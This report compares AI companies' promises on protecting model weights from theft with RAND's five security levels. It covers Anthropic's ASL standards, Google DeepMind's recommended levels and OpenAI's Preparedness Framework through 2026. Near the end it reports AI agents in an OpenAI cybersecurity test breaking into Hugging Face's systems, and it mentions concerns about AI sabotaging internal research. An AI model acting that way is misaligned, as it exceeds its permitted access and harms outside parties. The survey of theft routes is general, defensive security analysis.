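# AI Lab Watch's comparison of AI labs' model-weight security claims with the RAND security levels

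## What did AI Lab Watch compare, and what do the RAND security levels mean?

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website and blog AI Lab Watch, compared what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised about protecting their AI models from theft with a five-level security scale from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. He concluded that the companies were planning for about level 3 or 4, but that AI that greatly speeds up AI research would need level 5. He also expected the companies to fall short of their plans.

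AI labs need to protect their model weights, which are files of learned numbers. An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of these numbers, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer. Stein-Perlman (2025) explained in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* why this matters for safety. Customers normally reach a model through an API, an online interface that lets the developer keep the weights and block dangerous answers. A thief who has the weights can easily switch off such safeguards.

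Stealing a model also avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Rebuilding a model from scratch takes computing power, data and expertise, while a thief needs only enough computing power to run it and a description of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. A developer also can't take back a leaked copy. RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had permanently leaked by 2024.

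Someone other than the thief could use stolen weights to do harm. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a sophisticated group might steal weights that extremists could not have stolen themselves, and then sell them, publish them or store them carelessly.

### RAND's attackers and levels

Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote the RAND report after interviews with 32 experts, among them 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They chose to concentrate on weights partly because weights are easier to guard than other secrets. A model's architecture can leave the building in an engineer's head. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and most people who use them never need to read the files directly. (A later RAND report, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extends the method to research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents,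 conversations and people.)

The RAND team first collected 38 attack vectors (distinct ways of getting at the weights) in nine categories. Many are routine, such as exploiting outdated software, cracking passwords, and tricking employees. Others involve bribing staff, placing a spy as a job candidate, corrupting a supplier's code, or training an imitation of the model on its answers. The most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeover. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable RAND mentions that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

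RAND then sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. With the experts' help, it scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class, against an average technology company with only basic defences. These scores helped RAND place each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers can feasibly carry out the attack it blocks. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably feasible only for classes above OC3, so a company that has worried only about criminals may never have considered them.

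RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. The table gives the core of RAND's wording for each level and the resources that define each attacker.

| Level and attacker | RAND's wording | People, time and budget | Typical attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1, against OC1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | One person with broad security skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Multifactor authentication; access logs; basic training for new staff |
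| SL2, against OC2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | One person with broad security skills, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional lone hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt | Storage of weights on servers only; hardware security keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3, against OC3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Famous criminal groups; well-funded terrorists; disgruntled employees; industrial spies | Interfaces that make copying hard; an insider threat programme; two independent security layers |
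| SL4, against OC4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | 100 experienced professionals, a year, up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output rate; confidential computing; four independent security layers |
| SL5, against OC5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the institutions most capable in cyberattack | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network for weights; supervised access for everyone; eight independent security layers |

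Both scales are cumulative. An OC4 operation can do anything that an OC3 operation can, and an SL4 system includes every measure from SL1 to SL3. An operation's OC class depends on its resources, and the class title is only an illustration, so a criminal gang with a thousand world-class specialists and a billion dollars would count as OC5.

OC3 includes both insiders, such as a resentful engineer, and criminal groups, such as a ransomware gang. They attack in different ways, but RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The defences also overlap. An outsider who takes over an employee's account or laptop gains that employee's access, but is also limited by the same restrictions. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND names them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

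SL4 and SL5 both involve attacks by states, but they differ in how much priority the state gives to stealing the weights. The top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year. An OC5 operation is one of such a power's few top priorities, and its team can tailor its research to a single target. A company that promises to stop "states" could therefore mean either level, and RAND's budget figures for the two differ by a factor of 100.

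From SL3 upwards, many of the measures are designed for an attacker who may already be inside. At SL3, authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes illegitimate copying harder. SL4 moves the critical protections into hardware. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the chips process them, and a physical limit on the output rate slows theft because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, copying out one terabyte takes more than eleven days. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for production use, and the rules on moving data would stop even approved staff from taking much data out of the room.

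### What a level asserts

A security level is a judgement about probability, and the definitions of SL1 to SL4 all use the word "likely". A system that meets SL3 can therefore still lose its weights to a criminal group. RAND's feasibility scores apply to a single operation, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises with the number of attempts.

The wording for SL5 is even weaker. A system at that level "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand most of these operations, which is less than saying it probably would. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. Companies would first have to develop several of the measures, probably with help from the national security community.

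RAND's lists of measures are benchmarks that estimate the minimum needed for each security level. RAND describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and accepts that an organisation may reach the same goal by a somewhat different route. It does not certify companies. Counting measures would also be a poor test, because strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another. A forgotten, badly guarded copy of the weights can undo excellent security everywhere else. When someone outside a company rates it "about SL2", they are estimating from what the company has published, and companies publish little about their security.

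RAND also didn't specify which models need which level. Each level describes the attackers that a set of defences can probably stop, and whoever applies the scale decides which attackers a model needs protection from. When Stein-Perlman writes that a certain kind of AI calls for SL5, he is using RAND's definition of SL5 to state his own view of what that AI needs.

### AI Lab Watch and its scorecard

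Stein-Perlman introduced AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024 as a site that tracked what AI companies were doing about safety. He later rebuilt its main feature, a scorecard, from scratch. For the scorecard, he collected actions that companies could take to reduce extreme risks, gathered public information on whether they were taking them, and grouped the criteria into seven categories. He weighted the criteria by their current importance for safety and by how much they revealed about a company. The weights and many of the scores were judgement calls, and he wrote on the site's front page that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers."

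Readers questioned the scores in comments on his announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. One asked why the page displayed so many numbers if he did not "feel great about the numbers", and another asked what a score of 37% or 100% could mean. He replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed real information, and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing their value.

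The security category, "Prep for extreme security", made up 12% of the total score. It called on companies to prepare to protect model weights and code by the time AI massively boosts research and development, even against top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. This description of the attackers matches RAND's OC5 almost word for word, so the category measured preparation for SL5. The scores on AI Lab Watch on 13 July 2025 were as follows.

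| Company | Prep for extreme security | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 5% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 17% |
| Meta | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 0% | 3% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 1% |

OpenAI's zero means that Stein-Perlman found nothing to credit as preparation against the world's most capable attackers, not that OpenAI had no security. The two-point gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic is not very informative either, because the category has a weight of 12% and the gap changes the overall score by only about a quarter of a point. He gave no company more than 5% in this category, while Anthropic earned 68% for its contribution to safety research. He had expressed the same view in earlier notes on the companies: "nobody is prepared; nobody is trying to be prepared."

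He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so the scores are a snapshot of that summer.

### The two posts

The comparison with RAND's levels comes from two posts on the AI Lab Watch blog. Stein-Perlman published "AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights" between May and July 2025. In it he notes that Anthropic says it has implemented its ASL-3 Security Standard, which took effect that May. Reletter's index of the *AI Lab Watch* newsletter lists the post directly before one on ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released that July. The other post, on "load-bearing" safeguards, dates from 27 August 2025.

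For the earlier post, Stein-Perlman read the companies' published safety policies to see what security they foresaw for "10x AI", his term for AI as useful to an AI company as making its employees ten times faster. His finding of "SL3-4" is his interpretation of those policies and doesn't describe any system a company was running at the time.

Until about May 2025, the companies had said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company xAI began to say that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons. If so, safety depends on the safeguards holding (hence "load-bearing"), and a safeguard on the API does little good if extremists can get the weights. By August, Stein-Perlman was therefore also judging the companies' security for the models then in use. He thought SL3 appropriate for these models, since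 criminals might steal the weights and publish them. He found that the companies either did not claim to be secure against hacker groups or made dubious claims. In the same post, he returned to their plans for later models and again asked for SL5.

So he applied two standards, SL3 to models in use in mid-2025 and SL5 to AI that did not yet exist. A company could meet one and not the other. The evidence for each also differs. A claim about current security is already true or false, even if outsiders cannot check it, but a company can write a plan sincerely and still fail to carry it out.

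Anthropic's safeguard levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels by name, but Anthropic uses a separate scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and ASL-3 is not the same as SL3. Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 Security Standard to protect weights against most non-state attackers. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, while ASL-3 exempts employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic promised an ASL-4 Security Standard until February 2026 but never specified it in detail. That standard was meant to stop theft by states, so Stein-Perlman compared it to SL5.

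## What did Anthropic promise, and how well did the promise hold?

In 2025 Anthropic said it had put its ASL-3 Security Standard into practice and would adopt the ASL-4 standard by the time its models could dramatically speed up AI research. Both promises come from version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard eight days before activating it, and withdrew the ASL-4 promise in February 2026.

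### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Under the RSP, the security a model needs depends on what the model can do. A model needs ASL-3 security if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The standard is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." It covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees (with an exception discussed below), and state programmes that attack many targets with generic methods. It excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-like resources and can build new attacks from flaws unknown to software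 makers. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would add little to the harm such groups can already do.

Anthropic must meet four criteria to show that it complies. It must identify likely attackers and how they could reach the weights, follow established security frameworks, plan audits that include attacks by independent experts, and document how its models are protected on other companies' machines. The frameworks criterion, the most concrete of the four, covers access controls, trusted software and hardware, monitoring, and traps for intruders. Anthropic expected this work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. The company listed RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* among the guidance it would follow "where appropriate", but did not commit to a RAND level.

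If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it, the company had to use interim measures of equal strength or, failing that, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any comparable or stronger model.

### What Anthropic said it had built

Anthropic activated the standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed this protection but could no longer rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a selection from more than 100 new security controls.

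Employees who need access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically, so an attacker who takes over one account is less likely to reach the weights. Allowlisting on company devices lets only approved software run, which stops simpler malware. Anthropic also tightened reviews of changes to sensitive code and required its cloud partners to have equivalent controls.

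Anthropic thought its limits on outgoing data were the most unusual of these measures. Like the hardware limits in RAND's SL4, they slow theft by restricting how fast data can leave the computing environments where the weights are stored. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabits per second. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so copying them out would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, during which security staff could notice the traffic and block it. At 1 gigabit per second, the same theft would take about four and a half hours.

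Anthropic did not publish its limit. It called the controls "preliminary" and expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. In May 2025, then, it had a working control but not yet the full protection in the example.

Other details suggest that Anthropic barely met the standard. It had 5.2% of its employees in security and "security-adjacent" roles, near the bottom of the range it had set. Its next steps included reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to the new controls, so some controls evidently had gaps at launch. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic gave no results from tests of the finished system. It said the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

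### The exception for insiders

The RSP lists employees among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, but a footnote excludes some of them. Before 14 May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised insiders. A "sophisticated" insider is anyone who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access, regardless of skill.

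Anthropic (2026) calls this change "a minor revision" in the policy's online version history, and gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For weapons, the company was mainly worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a prompting trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than from theft. It also thought the few employees able to steal weights didn't change the risk much. For automated research, it was worried about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

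The argument about weapons is weaker if a thief publishes the weights, because one theft can then give a model without safeguards to as many people as a jailbreak would.

Stein-Perlman objected in his AI Lab Watch post that the exception probably covers many employees. He argued that many outsiders can hack an insider, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected even against organised cybercrime if the exception covered a large share of technical staff, because criminals typically hack an insider and use that person's access.

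Anthropic listed compromised employee devices first among its attack routes, and its standard should still stop a criminal who hijacks an engineer's laptop. Two-party approval also makes a single hijacked account less useful. But Anthropic no longer promised that its controls would stop an engineer from stealing the weights, and a hacker with the engineer's access faces much the same controls. This is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's claim about criminals, though it doesn't prove the claim false. The seriousness of the problem depends on how many people the exception covers, which Anthropic did not publish.

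Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic "presumably" made the change because it had to meet the standard and could not meet the old version. The wording and date of the change are documented, but this motive is not, and Anthropic gives a different one. The timing and the serious consequences of missing the standard fit his explanation, but a company that had sincerely revised its view of the threat would also have wanted to correct the text before activating the standard.

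### The dispute over cloud partners

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised a different problem in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). He argued that weights are only as safe as the data centres that hold them. Claude runs in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff could get physical access to a machine running Claude and, he thought, extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic had promised protection from corporate espionage teams, with no explicit exception for its own suppliers.

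Habryka considered such a theft unlikely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected because Anthropic's practice didn't match its written promise.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change on insiders addressed his concerns. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies and pointed out that a US government definition of insider threats seemed to support this reading.

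Much of the argument was then about who counts as an insider. Habryka and the people he had asked took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and thought the exception covered perhaps 50 to 100 people. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights. In their fuller exchange, Karnofsky conceded that even after asking around, he didn't know why the footnote referred to access to "systems".

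Under Karnofsky's narrower definition, Anthropic must stop attacks by technicians who can touch the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that it could, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Another commenter supported him by citing Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no way to reach customers' data. An outside security firm had found no gaps in that system. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He also took Anthropic's own paper on what data centres would need to withstand such attackers as a sign that existing ones fell short.

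Nobody in the thread had evidence about the machines that run Claude, so the technical question stayed open. But the exchange showed that, six months after activation, Anthropic's staff and well-informed outsiders disagreed about whom the standard excluded, which makes the promise very hard for an outsider to check.

### The ASL-4 promise

Version 2.2 describes the ASL-4 Security Standard only briefly. The standard "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", and Anthropic would add the details later. The company would need at least this standard for any model that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic expected such a model might need even stronger security, and it promised to specify the safeguards before training or deploying one.

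Stein-Perlman credited Anthropic as the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states. He still called the promise little better than "trust us", because Anthropic had published no plan for keeping it. For ASL-3, Anthropic had at least given a list of attackers, a set of criteria and a staffing target that outsiders could compare with its account. For ASL-4, it had given an aim and a trigger but no measures, tests or milestones.

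Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Stein-Perlman also judged that Anthropic was not on track to stop states from stealing its model weights by then.

### What replaced ASL-4

Anthropic rewrote the RSP on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that one company cannot make AI safe alone. Anthropic moved state-level security into the industry recommendations.

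In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for companies whose AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research. It also recommends that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. This is much stricter than ASL-3's treatment of insiders, but Anthropic does not promise to achieve it on its own.

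The recommended level may also be too low for its purpose. Anthropic wants developers to show that weight theft won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if the thieves are teams backed by top-tier states. RAND's SL4 protects against most of these states' standard operations, but protecting against their top-priority operations requires SL5. However, Anthropic says the requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so a company following the recommendation might need more than SL4.

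Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to work towards a set of public goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay development in some circumstances. For example, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model at the automated-research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The policy does not give a RAND level for Anthropic's current security.

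The public goals include "moonshot" projects, which are exploratory research into resisting the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists seven ideas from February. Several resemble RAND's measures, such as confidential computing throughout development and a system in which even researchers can access models only through an API. In April the company chose two projects. One was a small mock-up of its research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks. The other was a way to verify that an output came from a particular set of weights, which helps more against tampering than against theft.

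In May, Anthropic moved the first deadline for the mock-up from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more general security improvements (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, 2026). It also reported that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. RAND's SL5 requires the weights to be kept on an isolated network.

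The October update was more encouraging. Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, listed the controls it would need, and begun putting them into production. It planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". But Anthropic had focused most of the prototype work on measuring how much the restrictions would slow researchers down, and had given little attention to the physical security needed alongside them. This is useful preparation, but the company was not yet doing its research under extreme security.

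### The forecast for 2027

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

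The two thresholds are worded differently, so this finding doesn't prove that the old trigger for ASL-4 security had been reached. Version 2.2 refers to a model's ability to cause "dramatic acceleration". Version 3.4's threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects twice the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of AI, with a trend that points to further acceleration. Both describe AI that greatly speeds up its own development, but the old policy would have required protection against states, while the new one requires no particular level of security against them.

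Anthropic still has general security work to finish. In October 2026 it added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, which matter more as it builds its own data centres. It aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of general security improvements by 1 July 2027, although it thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic does not claim in the roadmap that it will be able to stop a determined state by either date. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts the security of frontier AI companies in general at about SL3.

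Anthropic keeps parts of its roadmap secret, so it may be further along than outsiders can tell. But on the public evidence, Stein-Perlman's forecast was right. As 2027 approaches, Anthropic is still preparing for state attackers and has withdrawn its promise to be ready for them.

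## What did Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise, and how firm were the promises?

Google DeepMind gave each dangerous capability a RAND security level, but only as a recommendation. OpenAI used firmer language and promised to halt development in some cases, but it did not say which attackers its security should stop. In 2026 Google DeepMind slightly raised its lowest level. OpenAI released a model that had reached the company's highest danger threshold, for which its 2025 policy set no security standard.

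### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind (2025) added security levels to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. This voluntary policy centres on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For each one, the company recommends security "generally aligned" with a RAND level.

Stein-Perlman found recommendations from SL2 to SL4 in that version. In the wording Stein-Perlman quoted, SL4 was for AI able to "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost" compared with people using AI tools. SL3 was for slightly less capable systems.

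The table summarises the recommendations in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, the company reworded capabilities and added a new lowest level.

| Capability | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to mount an OC3 theft |
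| Gives substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation make costlier security unnecessary |
| Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress substantially faster than historical rates | SL3 | A thief could reach more powerful models sooner, but the speed-up would depend on more than the weights |
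| "Can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more powerful AI, perhaps with catastrophic results |

Google DeepMind added its own level, SL2+, to RAND's scale. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The measures include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, and mock attacks that imitate skilled hacking groups.

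The reasoning about weapons doesn't account for people who can't steal a model themselves but could get it from a more capable thief. Stein-Perlman complained in August 2025 that the companies avoided discussing this possibility.

A model meets the SL3 description only once it "has been used" to speed up AI development, so a company that waited for this evidence would strengthen its security after the model had become worth stealing. Google DeepMind plans to use "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a critical level, and may also track its own rate of research progress. A warning helps only if the company can then improve its security fast enough. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a company reaching a threshold won't necessarily have the matching security in place, or be able to turn it on.

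### How firm are the recommendations?

Stein-Perlman criticised the 2025 framework for giving no details that would make the security plans credible, for having no transparency or accountability mechanisms, and for repeatedly describing the planned responses as only recommendations.

Google DeepMind now gives a little more detail, with a list of examples for SL2+ but only a sentence each for SL3 and SL4. SL3 "may include" controls that stop anyone from getting access alone, hardened infrastructure, and measures against copying data out. SL4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security. The company says it is adopting RAND's goals and principles, not RAND's lists of concrete measures. RAND warned against treating those lists as a compliance regime, so this is a fair reading of the scale, but it leaves outsiders little to check.

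Accountability is still mostly internal. Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year, tests its infrastructure with simulated break-ins, and has internal bodies that decide whether a risk is acceptable. It "may" involve outside parties, and it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. None of this would let an outsider confirm that a particular model has SL3 protection.

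The levels are also only recommendations. Google DeepMind can continue developing or deploying a model without the recommended security if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". It could make that assessment because its security matches what other companies apply to similar models. The company says its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, so the framework isn't a reliable guide to how well Google protects its weights.

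The evidence about Google DeepMind's security is better for August 2025. The company had just released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it said might have dangerous capabilities related to weapons, and it said it had implemented SL2. Stein-Perlman called this claim "totally credible", although the company did not justify it. He objected because he thought such models needed SL3.

Google DeepMind has moved towards his position with SL2+. Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups are the attackers that RAND's SL3 covers. However, the company still treats SL2+ as weaker than SL3. Measures "designed to address" a risk may also fall short of RAND's test, which requires that the system can probably stop the attack.

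### OpenAI's High standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI set two thresholds in each area. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat.

A model that reaches High in any of the three areas needs security that meets OpenAI's High standard. The standard has six themes.

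| Theme | What OpenAI requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Map attackers and their routes to the models; review the analysis regularly | Which attackers the analysis must cover |
| Defence in depth | Use overlapping barriers, such as physical security, separated networks and encryption; trust no user or device by default | How many independent barriers, and how strong |
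| Access management | Limit access to what each job needs; use multifactor authentication; log and review access | How many people can reach the weights, and when a second person must approve |
| Secure development and supply chain | Test code; have several people approve critical changes; vet suppliers | What suppliers must prove |
| Operational security | Monitor systems around the clock; fix known flaws; stage mock attacks | Which attackers the mock attacks imitate |
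| Auditing and transparency | Use outside auditors; share findings internally and summarise them publicly | How often, and in how much detail |

OpenAI says it designed these practices against "external and internal adversaries", a phrase that could cover anyone from an amateur hacker to a foreign intelligence agency. It aligns them with frameworks such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which many ordinary companies use. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has problems with its exceptions, but it does list the attackers it covers.

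Stein-Perlman thought the themes sounded like "SL2 or slightly better", but this was a guess from a vague text. In another post on his blog, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that it was "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these".

He did not match the themes to RAND's measures one by one, but a rough comparison makes his guess understandable. RAND's examples for SL1 include multifactor authentication and access logs, and outside reviews first appear at SL2. OpenAI's attention to internal threats and layered defences points towards SL3. Nothing in OpenAI's list is as specific or demanding as SL4's confidential computing or hardware limits on output. But a company could meet a "data encryption" requirement with a basic system or a very strong one, so the same text could describe security well above SL2.

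In August 2025 Stein-Perlman similarly guessed that OpenAI's actual security was slightly above SL2. OpenAI had said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks from its newest models. It seemed to believe it met its High standard, but he found that it did not say so explicitly.

His overall finding that the companies were planning for SL3 or SL4 therefore fits OpenAI poorly. Those levels come most directly from Google DeepMind's framework. OpenAI had one standard that sounded to him like SL2 and a higher one it had not yet written.

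Stein-Perlman was also sceptical of the promise to summarise audit findings publicly. He called it "fuzzy" and said OpenAI had ignored similar commitments before. His text does not name those commitments, so this charge is harder to assess than his criticism of the wording, which anyone can check against the framework.

xAI's claim was more specific about attackers but less believable. In August 2025 it said its security was sufficient to prevent "critical model information from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor". Taken literally, this covers well-funded criminal groups, which would put xAI near SL3 or above. Stein-Perlman found the claim very implausible because few technology companies are that secure, even Google did not claim to be, and xAI offered no evidence. He added that news broke the same day that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of conversations with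 its chatbot, Grok. This is weak evidence against xAI's claim, since a company may guard its model weights separately. xAI said nothing about its future security.

### The Critical threshold

OpenAI had no security standard for Critical models in 2025, but it promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Stein-Perlman's summary mentions only that OpenAI would define the standard later, which makes the promise sound weaker than it was. The promise gave OpenAI a strong reason to write the standard, but also a strong reason to decide that its models were not yet Critical.

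For AI research, OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can fully automate the work. Either of two signs is enough. One is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The other is a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example). That pace must last for several months.

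Stein-Perlman wrote that this threshold sounded very high. He did not explain why, but his estimates suggest a reason. He thought that 10x AI would speed up AI progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour. A company could therefore have the AI that he thought required SL5 without reaching OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for AI-accelerated progress is lower, at a twofold speed-up.

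The speed test would also give a late warning. OpenAI would need about three months to confirm the trend, and at four weeks per generation it could go through three generations of models in that time, each more valuable to a thief than the last. A superhuman research agent might trigger the threshold sooner, but OpenAI's definition includes no test for one.

### A Critical model arrives

Cybersecurity was the first area in which OpenAI said a model might have reached a Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. Stein-Perlman had thought this threshold sounded very high too. Sixteen months after publishing it, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had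 crossed it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI promised stricter controls, including better protection and encryption of model weights. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

By then OpenAI was already tightening its security because of a separate incident, in which AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, but continued smaller-scale training and allowed Astra work that met its new requirements.

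OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September.

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It wrote stricter security requirements before it gave Astra the Critical rating, and the 2025 framework did not require it to publish them. But it described only partial pauses, and its August and September announcements contain no Critical security standard that outsiders could compare with the High one. In August OpenAI also said it would revise the framework for more capable models.

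According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, the company already encrypts checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), restricts access to them, limits outgoing network traffic, monitors for attempts to copy weights out, and runs an insider-risk programme. These measures are more concrete than the themes of 2025, and the limits on outgoing traffic resemble one of Anthropic's main defences. But OpenAI's account of these controls includes no RAND level, list of attackers, or audit results, so an outsider still cannot tell whether the controls would stop a criminal group, let alone a state.

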